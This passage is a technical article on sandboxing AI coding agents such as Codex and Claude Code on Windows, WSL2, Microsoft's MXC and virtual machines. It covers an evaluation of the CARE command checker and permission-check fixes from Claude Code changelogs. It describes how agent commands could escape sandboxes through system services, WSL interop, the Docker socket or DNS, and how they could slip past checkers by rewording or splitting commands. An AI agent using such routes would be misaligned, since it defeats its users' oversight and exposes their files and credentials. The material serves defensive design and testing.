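OpenAI still offers the first version, called `unelevated`, and Codex falls back to it when setup fails. Setup can fail because the user declines the administrator prompt or because company policy forbids new local users, firewall changes or the type of login that the sandbox users need. Company laptops are therefore the most likely to end up with advisory network limits, and also the most likely to hold domain credentials. Administrators who deploy Codex should check which version each machine uses.

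By default, both versions now run commands on a private desktop, which separates sandboxed programs from the windows of the developer's other applications. Without this separation, a program confined to one folder might still be able to send keystrokes to an unconfined one.

### Claude Code and the WSL route

In May 2026 Anthropic said it planned a sandbox for Claude Code on native Windows, but its September and October 2026 documentation still described it as unavailable. On macOS, Linux and WSL2, the sandbox covers PowerShell commands as well as bash, so the gap comes from the operating system, not the shell.

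If an administrator makes the sandbox compulsory with `failIfUnavailable`, Claude Code does not start on native Windows. For organisations that use both Windows and macOS or Linux, Anthropic suggests applying the setting only on macOS and Linux, or having Windows users run Claude Code inside WSL2 or a container.

Inside WSL2, both Claude Code and Codex use their Linux sandboxes, but two links lead back to Windows.

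Windows drives appear inside WSL, so commands run there can reach Windows files. Claude Code's sandbox stops a command from writing to `/mnt/c` unless the project is there, but by default the command can read it. The developer's Windows documents are then as exposed as they would be on Windows itself. SoluTerminal's *Running Claude Code and Codex on Windows* (2026) recommends keeping repositories in the Linux home directory, which is also faster, and turning off the automatic mounting of Windows drives.

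The other link lets Linux commands start Windows programs. WSL passes the request through a Unix socket to Windows, which starts the program as an ordinary Windows process. Bubblewrap can't restrict that process, so it could write to the user profile or use the network with the Windows user's permissions.

Claude Code can block this request, but only with the optional seccomp filter, because bubblewrap alone doesn't close the socket. A developer who follows the basic instructions and skips the filter gets a sandbox that limits Linux processes but may still let them start unsandboxed Windows ones. WSL also has a setting that disables launching Windows programs. Using both the filter and this setting makes sense for an agent that runs untrusted code.

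With both links closed, WSL2 offers stronger protection than any unsandboxed tool on Windows. It suits web services, Python projects and other software that also runs on Linux, but not projects that need Windows itself, such as desktop applications built with Microsoft's older tools. For those, the developer would have to reopen the link to Windows programs for every build, which is when code from the project's dependencies runs.

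### Processes that a system service starts

Most sandboxes pass their limits from a process to its children. If a sandboxed command uses a service already running outside the sandbox to start a program, the new process is a child of the service and inherits none of the sandbox's limits. WSL's link to Windows is one example of this problem.

Windows and Unix systems both have services that can act for a caller. On Windows, the WMI service, the Task Scheduler and some COM objects can start programs for a caller. On Linux, systemd, which manages background services, can do the same, as can Docker's background service. On macOS, one application can request actions from another by sending messages called Apple Events.

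A designer must decide whether sandboxed commands can contact each service and, if so, whose rights a process started by that service will have.

Blocking sandboxed commands from contacting programs outside the sandbox is safer than allowing it. This is fairly practical on Linux and macOS, because commands mostly contact those programs through sockets or system messages that the sandbox can block. Claude Code's seccomp filter blocks Unix sockets, and its macOS sandbox blocks Apple Events by default. Users can allow Apple Events so that commands such as `open` work, but Anthropic warns that sandboxed commands can then launch other applications outside the sandbox. A repository's own settings can't allow Apple Events.

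Docker is the hardest case because developers need it, but access to its socket can amount to root access. If the sandbox blocks the socket, selected Docker commands have to run outside it, and the system again relies on a command checker, with its usual weaknesses, to decide which ones to allow. For example, a rule might let `docker compose` run unsandboxed, but that command follows instructions in a project file that the agent can edit first.

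Refusing requests to system services is harder on Windows, because ordinary programs rely on those services for many routine jobs and a write-restricted token isn't designed to block the requests. The account that a new process runs under therefore matters more. A service may start the process with a fresh token for the caller's account, without the restricted list. In Codex's first version that account was the developer's, so the process could have had the developer's full rights. In the elevated version it should be a sandbox user's. The process might then escape the extra write check, but it still couldn't write to most of the developer's files, and the firewall rule would still apply to an offline user.

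OpenAI created the separate accounts for the firewall, but an equally good reason to have them may be that limits attached to an account can still apply when a command makes a request to a service. Limits that pass only from a parent process to its children don't carry over to the service.

Services can also use the network for a command without starting anything. Windows normally sends DNS lookups through a shared system service, so a firewall rule for one user may not match them. This matters in practice because the 0DIN demonstration fetched its instructions through DNS. In Claude Code's Linux sandbox, an ordinary lookup from inside the command fails because the command's namespace has no network. Wiesen doesn't discuss DNS, so anyone relying on a similar design should check whether it blocks these lookups.

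### Microsoft's isolation features for agents

Microsoft has since started to build such a sandbox into Windows. In late 2025 it previewed the agent workspace, a separate Windows session in which an agent operates desktop applications under its own account. The workspace was designed for agents that click and type, and it did little for a coding agent that has to run commands in the developer's project.

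At its Build conference in June, Microsoft (2026) introduced Microsoft Execution Containers (MXC). A harness developer declares which files, network destinations, processes and parts of the user interface a command may use, and Windows enforces these limits while the command runs. MXC became generally available on 7 October 2026, with libraries for Rust, .NET and Node.js, according to CodeReport Global's *Microsoft MXC 1.0* (2026).

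MXC is a common interface to several kinds of isolation of differing strength. Microsoft's *Build and run agents locally on Windows* lists process isolation and session containment. *Microsoft built the agent sandbox into Windows itself* describes process isolation as the fast option, already used by GitHub's command-line agent, and says that session isolation also cuts an agent off from the user's clipboard and screen. MXC's stronger options include isolation backed by the processor's virtualisation hardware.

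A reviewer therefore learns little from knowing that a tool uses MXC without also knowing which kind. The designer still has to write the policy, and one that lets a command read the whole user profile exposes the same tokens that Codex's read grants do.

Speed doesn't seem to be a serious obstacle to sandboxing. Unsloth, whose software runs language models on a user's own machine, measured an added delay per tool call of 164 milliseconds for MXC on Windows, 110 for Seatbelt on macOS and 50 for bubblewrap on Linux. These are one company's figures for its own tool, and the machines may have differed. A sixth of a second matters little for a command that installs packages or runs tests, but the delays would add up for an agent that issues hundreds of quick commands.

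Millward (2026), in *Microsoft's AI-Powered Windows Strategy*, reported in October that Microsoft planned to add policies for MXC "soon" to Intune, its service that lets administrators manage company devices. Until Microsoft adds them, the limits depend mostly on the harness that requests them.

OpenAI was one of MXC's first partners, according to *Microsoft launches MXC, an OS-level sandbox for AI agents* (2026), although Bolin's November 2026 article still presents the Codex sandbox as OpenAI's own work on all three systems. Anyone starting a Windows shell tool now should try MXC before copying OpenAI's design, because it could spare them that design's local users, firewall rules and permanent changes to file permissions. But MXC has been generally available for only two months, and its support varies with the version of Windows, so a tool for older machines will need a fallback.

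### Virtual machines

A virtual machine has its own operating system, with its own files, accounts and services. If a command inside it uses a service to start a program, that program also runs inside the virtual machine. Hostile code can read only the files that somebody has put in the virtual machine. To reach the developer's other files, it would need a flaw in the virtualisation software or a connection that the designer left open, such as WSL2's links to Windows.

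Isolation this strong is inconvenient, as OpenAI found when it considered Windows Sandbox. The virtual machine needs its own copy of the compilers and other tools, and a way to receive the project and return the results. Sharing the project folder is simple, but a mistaken deletion inside the virtual machine then deletes the real files. Giving the agent a separate clone and reviewing its changes before merging them avoids this. The agent also needs some credentials, for example to download private packages. These should be temporary and narrow in scope, because hostile code in the virtual machine can steal anything there. Network limits remain necessary for the same reason.

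Some tools hide much of this work. *External sandboxes for coding agents* (Willison, 2026) describes prototypes that leave the harness on the developer's machine but run every command from Claude Code, Codex or Pi in a Linux sandbox that can access only chosen folders and hosts. This separation keeps the harness's keys out of the sandbox. One prototype uses WebAssembly, a portable format for running confined code; another uses Apple's container software; and the third uses QEMU, which emulates a whole computer. Because every command runs on Linux, projects that need Windows can't use this approach.

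Cloud services move the virtual machine off the laptop. Claude Code's web version runs each task in a cloud virtual machine, according to InfoQ (2025). Commands then can't reach the laptop's profile, registry or domain credentials, though the repository and any keys the task needs still have to go to the cloud.

The table below compares the main choices for a Windows laptop. It omits MXC because MXC's properties depend on the kind of isolation the harness selects.

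| Choice | Where commands can write | Network limits | A program that a service starts | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex, `unelevated` | workspace, and folders open to Everyone | advisory | may have the developer's rights | weak network limits |
| Codex, `elevated` | workspace, and folders open to Everyone | firewall rule for the offline user | should have only a sandbox user's rights | administrator setup |
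| Claude Code in WSL2, sandbox on | project and a temporary folder | proxy with a list of hosts | may run on Windows unless the designer blocks it | Linux tools only |
| Separate virtual machine | inside the virtual machine, and any shared folder | whatever the designer sets | stays inside | separate tools and files |

For the cloned repository in the earlier example, the choice depends mainly on which operating system the tests require. If they run on Linux, WSL2 with the sandbox on and both links to Windows disabled would contain them with few drawbacks. If they need Windows, the elevated Codex sandbox protects most of the developer's files and blocks ordinary outgoing connections, but lets the tests read much of the profile. A developer who has serious doubts about the repository should use a Windows virtual machine with no personal files or domain credentials.

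## Testing the checks and recording what runs

Even in a good sandbox, a command can delete uncommitted work or read a stored token, so a designer still needs to know how often the command checker is wrong. A checker can let a dangerous command through or block a harmless one. A designer can easily reduce either error by accepting more of the other, so a useful test measures both.

### How the CARE checker scores a command

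Liu and colleagues measured both errors for CARE, their checker for bash and sh commands on Linux. CARE checks each command in three stages without running it.

**Canonicalization** puts the command into a standard form. For example, it extracts a command from an enclosing `sh -c` so later stages can examine it directly.

**Attribution** parses the command into a syntax tree and gives it four scores between 0 and 1:

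- The *meaning* score depends on the kind of command. A list of about 250 command names puts read-only commands such as `ls` at 0, downloads at 0.40 and the most destructive commands at 1. A name that isn't on the list gets 0.35.
- The *path* score depends on which files the command names and whether it reads or writes them. Reading an ordinary system file scores 0.10, and writing to it scores 0.70. Private keys score at least 0.85 either way.
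- The *pattern* score comes from 139 rules for known dangerous combinations, most of them taken from MITRE's ATT&CK.
- The *structure* score is 1 for a pipe into an interpreter, but only 0.05 for an ordinary pipe.

CARE then combines the four:

score = 0.3 × meaning + 0.3 × path + 0.3 × pattern + 0.1 × structure

It allows a command that scores below 0.15, blocks one that scores 0.35 or more, and treats anything between as uncertain.

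**Resolution** settles the uncertain cases. CARE blocks a command outright if one piece of evidence is strong, such as a write to a protected folder. It sends the rest to a language model, with instructions to block when in doubt.

One example is an `rsync` command that copies a finished build to another machine. It scores 0.40 for meaning, 0.75 for pattern and 0 for the other two. Its combined score is 0.345, just below the threshold for an automatic block. The language model classified it as safe, and CARE let it run.

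### What CARE caught and what it blocked

The main test used 549 commands, 220 dangerous and 329 safe. Most of the dangerous ones came from Atomic Red Team, a public library of commands that imitate attackers, and most of the safe ones from NL2Bash, a collection of bash commands paired with English descriptions. Liu and colleagues tuned CARE on other commands and kept variants of the same command in the same set, so the test wouldn't contain near-copies of the tuning examples.

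| Checker | Dangerous commands caught | Safe commands blocked | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 regular-expression rules (text patterns) | 17.27% | 0% | 0.01 ms |
| Language model asked about every command | 67.27% | 11.25% | 45.90 ms |
| Granite Guardian, a safety model from IBM | 82.27% | 45.90% | 17.25 ms |
| CARE without its language model | 75.91% | 1.82% | 0.34 ms |
| CARE | 75.91% | 0.91% | 2.32 ms |

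CARE caught 167 of the 220 dangerous commands and blocked three of the 329 safe ones. Its language model handled only 23 commands, and the model's only contribution was to reverse three false alarms, all involving `rsync`.

Granite Guardian caught slightly more but blocked nearly half of the safe commands, which would make an agent very hard to use. In a separate test of 300 harmless tasks, with up to five turns each, an agent solved 65.33% both with CARE and with no checker, but only 49.33% with Granite Guardian.

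Liu and colleagues measured each part's contribution by removing the parts one at a time from the version without a language model. With all its parts, that version caught 75.91% of dangerous commands. The share fell to 42.27% without the meaning score, 52.73% without the path score, 60.91% without the patterns, and 73.18% without the syntax tree and structure score.

The threshold for automatic approval affected the results as much as CARE's components did. When the researchers lowered it from 0.15 to 0.10, CARE without its model caught 96.82% of the dangerous commands but blocked 23.10% of the safe ones. Many of the dangerous commands that CARE misses therefore score about the same as safe ones, so no threshold will separate them.

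CARE did worse on commands that a model had written. The researchers prompted Qwen3-Coder-30B, an open-weight coding model, to carry out harmful actions, collected 600 of its commands and ran them in a container. With no checker, 74.83% ran successfully. CARE without its language model reduced this to 37.33%, but full CARE reduced it only to 52.50%, because the language model approved commands that the scores alone would have blocked. That language model was also Qwen3-Coder-30B, and Liu and colleagues suggest that it may have judged the commands plausible for that reason. They didn't test other pairings, but a designer who adds a model as a second check has reason to pick a different model from the agent's. CARE without its language model looks like the better choice where prompt injection is the main worry, though it raises a few more false alarms.

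### When dangerous commands are rare

Forty per cent of the commands in the main test were dangerous. In ordinary use the share is far smaller, and this changes what an alarm means. Suppose an agent issues 10,000 commands, of which ten are dangerous, and CARE performs as it did in the test:

- Of the 10 dangerous commands, it catches 75.91%, or about 8, and misses about 2.
- Of the 9,990 harmless commands, it blocks 0.91%, or about 91.

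CARE therefore blocks about 99 commands, only 8 of which are dangerous. A user reviewing them all would see more than eleven false alarms for every dangerous command. Granite Guardian would catch about as many dangerous commands but would raise about 4,585 false alarms.

Liu and colleagues repeat the calculation with 100 dangerous commands instead of ten. CARE then catches 76 of them and raises about 90 false alarms, so nearly half of its alarms are correct. The checker is the same in both cases, and the number of false alarms hardly changes. Nobody has a good figure for the share of commands that are dangerous, which will vary with the model, the user and the project.

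Sending 91 false alarms to the user would add to approval fatigue, so a harness should first return a blocked command to the model with the reason, as with PowerShell constructs that the checker can't interpret. The two missed commands need a sandbox or a backup because they won't trigger a prompt.

### Why test rates may not carry over to use

Three false alarms are too few to estimate the rate precisely. A standard 95% confidence interval for three in 329 is about 0.3% to 2.6%, which would mean 31 to 264 false alarms in the example.

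The choice of harmless commands matters even more. CARE blocked between 8.13% and 13.04% of safe commands from outside the main test, or roughly 800 to 1,300 false alarms in the example. That collection deliberately included commands that look dangerous, such as ones that clear temporary files, so it may overstate the false alarm rate. But coding agents routinely clear temporary files, and they tend to write longer commands than the people who wrote the ones in NL2Bash.

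The dangerous commands are unrepresentative too, because they came mainly from collections of attacks, and agents also cause damage by accident. The agent that emptied a user's C: drive, for example, was tidying up and got the quoting wrong. CARE doesn't receive the user's request, so it can't detect that a routine deletion has the wrong target unless the path itself looks sensitive.

It also judges each command separately. An agent can download a script in one command and run it in another, or reword a blocked command and try again. If each version had the same 24% chance of getting past CARE, at least one of three attempts would succeed 56% of the time. Real attempts aren't independent, so the true figure could be higher or lower.

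The study covers only bash and sh on Linux, so none of these rates applies to PowerShell or cmd.exe. Even wrapping 65 dangerous bash commands for closely related Unix shells (zsh, dash and busybox) changed CARE's decision on seven of the 65 in each shell.

The results from removing CARE's parts suggest that its lists of command names, sensitive paths and dangerous patterns would be the hard part of a Windows version. These lists contributed most to CARE's performance, and they describe Unix. PowerShell's excellent parser would replace the part that contributed least. The syntax tree would probably matter more in PowerShell, where a method call can delete a file without any command name, but its contribution should be measured again rather than assumed from the bash figures. A team without measurements for its Windows checker should treat both error rates as unknown and rely more on the sandbox.

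### Repairs to Claude Code's permission checks

A changelog shows some of the errors that a tool's makers found after release. Anthropic's *Changelog* (2026) covers Claude Code's PowerShell tool from its first preview, in version 2.1.84 on 26 March 2026. From that release to version 2.1.114 on 18 April, 14 entries describe fixes to the permission checks for Bash and four describe fixes to those for PowerShell. One PowerShell entry combines four fixes, so the table counts seven PowerShell changes. The table leaves out a summary that overlaps with later Bash entries, and changes to hooks, permission modes and rules that aren't specific to one shell.

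| General cause | Bash | PowerShell |
|---|---|---|
| The checker misread how a command was put together | 4 | 3 |
| It treated a risky program, option or variable as harmless | 3 | 2 |
| It misjudged a file or network target | 2 | 1 |
| It let a command leave the sandbox without asking | 1 | 0 |
| It asked needlessly, or failed to match a rule | 4 | 0 |
| The entry gives no detail | 0 | 1 |
| Total | 14 | 7 |

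The two shells share the general causes but not the particular errors, so a team could fix all the Bash errors and still have all the PowerShell ones. In Bash, deny rules had failed to match a command inside a wrapper such as `sudo`. In PowerShell, an `&` at the end of a line, which starts a background job in version 7, could get a command past the check, and deny rules became weaker when parsing failed. Another PowerShell fix makes the harness ask whenever an argument to an external program contains both a double quotation mark and a space, because Windows PowerShell 5.1 may split it into different arguments.

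A later fix shows that a port can depend on details unfamiliar to bash users. Windows versions of PowerShell have built-in functions named `cd..` and `cd\`, with no space, and others that change drive when the user types a letter and a colon. According to NewReleases' *github CometixSpace/claude-code v2.1.149*, a copy of the release notes, Claude Code's checker had not treated these functions as changing the working directory, so a later command could read files outside the workspace.

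Claude Code's Bash tool has also needed fixes on Windows. In August, Anthropic changed how the Bash check handled a type of symbolic link found on Windows, then withdrew the change in the next release, according to NewReleases' *github anthropics/claude-code v2.1.233*. That release also stopped auto mode from repeatedly asking about ordinary commands that change folder and save their output. In December, version 2.1.335 fixed a fault that cut off long commands as they were passed to Git Bash, according to Releasebot's *Claude Code Updates & Release Notes* (2026). The fault was a security problem because the shortened command was not the one the checker had approved.

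Repairs to the older Bash checks also continue on every system. Classmethod's *Claude Code v2.1.246 Major Updates* (2026) reports an August fix that makes the harness always prompt the user about a malformed command ending in `&&` or `||`. According to Anthropic (2026), until November some path checks missed `cp` and `mv` when the agent wrote the program's full path, as in `/bin/cp`. In September, Anthropic withdrew one repair because it blocked harmless commands such as `time -p make build`. That change had applied file deny rules to Bash lines that the checker couldn't analyse.

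The count can't show which shell has the safer checks. During those weeks the PowerShell tool was mostly an optional preview, and a gradual rollout began only on 16 April, so few people could have found its faults. The lack of fixes for needless prompts may only mean that few users had complained yet. Later periods are hard to compare with the first because usage changed again when Anthropic made PowerShell the shell tool on Windows machines without bash.

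The entries also differ in importance. One PowerShell fix prevents a command from hanging in the debugger, while one Bash fix closes a gap that could have let an attacker run any code. The total depends on how Anthropic groups fixes into entries, and it cannot include faults that nobody has found. *Claude Code Release Pulse* (AR, 2026) counted 56 entries in April 2025 and 735 in August 2026, from almost the same number of releases. A rising number of permission fixes could therefore reflect more new code or fuller notes, with no change in the quality of the checks.

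### A test plan for both shells

The same rule text can mean different things in two shells, so a cross-shell test should start from observable outcomes. For example, a test of "Never delete files" can check that a marker file still exists afterwards. The team can then write several commands for each shell that would break the policy, and similar ones that should run.

| Expected outcome | Cases for bash | Cases for PowerShell | How to confirm it |
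|---|---|---|---|
| A marker file survives | `rm`; `find` with its delete option; a Python script | `Remove-Item` and each alias; a method of a file object; `rmdir` through cmd.exe; a Python script | look for the file |
| Listing files never causes a prompt | `ls` with common options | `Get-ChildItem`, `gci` and `dir`, in mixed case | harness records |
| A dummy key outside the project stays private | a read through a symbolic link | a read through a junction; a read after `cd..` | search the output for the key |
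| The command contacts no other machine | a download; a redirection to a network address | a download by cmdlet and by .NET method; a UNC path | a listener on a test network |
| A broken check blocks the command | no parser; a hook that crashes; an overlong command | the same, plus a parser that exceeds its time limit | look for a marker that the command would create |

The team should run these cases in a disposable virtual machine that holds no real credentials, and restore it after each case so that a deletion in one case doesn't affect the next. The full set of environments is bash on Linux and macOS, Git Bash, WSL2, Windows PowerShell 5.1, and PowerShell 7 on Windows and on Unix. Few teams need all of them, but PowerShell 5.1 and 7 need separate runs on Windows because they differ in syntax and in how they pass arguments. Some expected results depend on the operating system, such as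 whether `ls` matches a rule for `Get-ChildItem`.

Each case needs three runs. The first tests the checker with the sandbox off, because a sandbox that stops a deletion can hide the checker's failure to notice it. The second tests the sandbox with the checker set to allow everything. The third uses both, as in normal work, mainly to test whether they interfere with each other. For example, a command that fails inside the sandbox should not then run outside it just because an allow rule matches.

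For each run, the tester compares the checker's decision, the program that actually ran and the arguments it received, and the state of the machine afterwards. The final state can be correct even when the command was wrong. For example, if a quoting error sends a deletion to a folder that doesn't exist, the marker file survives, and only the recorded arguments show the error.

Hand-written cases can't measure the false-positive rate, because people write them to be difficult. A team can estimate the rate by passing commands from its own past sessions through the checker without running them. If a checker blocks none of 300 harmless commands, its true false-positive rate could still be about 1%. Showing that the rate is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 harmless commands with no false alarm. Linux commands can't be used to estimate the rate for PowerShell, so a team that is new to Windows may have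 to collect PowerShell commands for a few weeks with the checker set to ask for approval more often.

Testers should supplement the fixed cases with some live agent sessions, since a model will write forms of command that nobody on the team thought of. They can add any surprising command to the fixed set. They should rerun the whole set after each update to the harness, the shell or Windows. Claude Code's withdrawn fixes show that a case that passed in one release can fail in the next, and the fault that Patch My PC found in Constrained Language Mode arrived with a Windows upgrade.

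### What Windows and Linux can record

Windows and Unix can both record what an agent's commands do, but the most useful logging is usually off until an administrator enables it, and the two systems log different things.

**PowerShell script block logging** writes code to an event log just before PowerShell runs it. The log includes method calls and code that a script builds from text, because PowerShell logs each block once it has the finished code, at about the point where AMSI scans it. The log doesn't record whether the code succeeded or what a separate program did afterwards. Windows PowerShell 5.1 and PowerShell 7 have separate settings and logs, so an administrator who enables logging only for 5.1 will miss code that the harness runs through `pwsh.exe`.

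**Windows process auditing** adds an entry to the Security log for each new process, including its account and parent process. The entry includes the command line only if the administrator turns on another setting. Cmdlets and .NET methods leave no entry. Windows can also audit access to chosen files and registry keys, which records a deletion regardless of which code performed it.

**The Linux audit system** can record every program that starts, with its arguments as a list, and access to files that an administrator selects. The list preserves the boundaries between arguments, unlike a Windows command line. Bash does some work without starting a program, such as redirecting text into `.bashrc`, and the audit system records that change only if a rule covers the file. Bash doesn't normally save history for the non-interactive commands that a harness sends, so its history can't replace the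 audit system.

**eBPF tools** use small programs that the Linux kernel checks and then runs whenever a chosen event occurs. They can track new processes, opened files and network connections together, so a reviewer can link a package's install script to the address it contacted. They may drop events under heavy load, so a tester should make sure the tool reports any losses.

| Action | Windows records | Linux records |
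|---|---|---|
| The shell's usual delete command | script block log names `Remove-Item` | process record shows `rm` and its arguments |
| Deletion by a .NET method in PowerShell | script block log shows the method call | the same, if PowerShell logging is on |
| Deletion by a Python script file | process record names the script; file auditing shows the deletion | the same |
| Redirection into a start-up file | script block log, or file auditing | file auditing or an eBPF tool |
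| Connection by a program in a package | process record shows the program, but not the connection | an eBPF tool can show both |

Windows process auditing doesn't cover Linux programs inside WSL2, because they run on a separate kernel. A team that uses WSL2 as its sandbox needs Linux logging inside it and Windows logging outside it, especially if commands can still start Windows programs.

System logs don't record why the harness let a command run. Claude Code can send its own records to a company's monitoring system through OpenTelemetry, a common format for such data. According to Anthropic, the records of permission decisions can include the text of the Bash command since May, if an administrator turns on the extra detail, and since October they distinguish decisions by auto mode's classifier from decisions by permission rules. The announcement about command text mentions Bash but not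 PowerShell, so a Windows team should confirm that the records include the text of PowerShell commands too.

Harness records can also change without much warning. On 21 October, Anthropic added an event for every tool call that a safety check had blocked or flagged, and on 27 October it stopped sending that event. An alert based on the event would have stopped firing. Test runs should therefore include a command that the harness is certain to block, followed by a search for the record it should produce.

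To use the records together, a reviewer has to match each harness decision with the processes that followed. Times and process numbers are usually enough for one agent, but not for several working at once. Anthropic addressed this for the Bash tool in version 2.1.98 by passing commands an identifier that monitoring software can follow. On Windows, a sandbox that uses separate accounts, as Codex's does, has the side benefit that the account name in each log entry distinguishes the agent's processes from the developer's.

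A command that runs with the developer's rights can edit any log file the developer can edit, including the harness's own session transcripts, so an administrator should send copies to another machine as events occur. The administrator should also limit who can read the copies, because a logged command line or script block may contain a password or access token in plain text.
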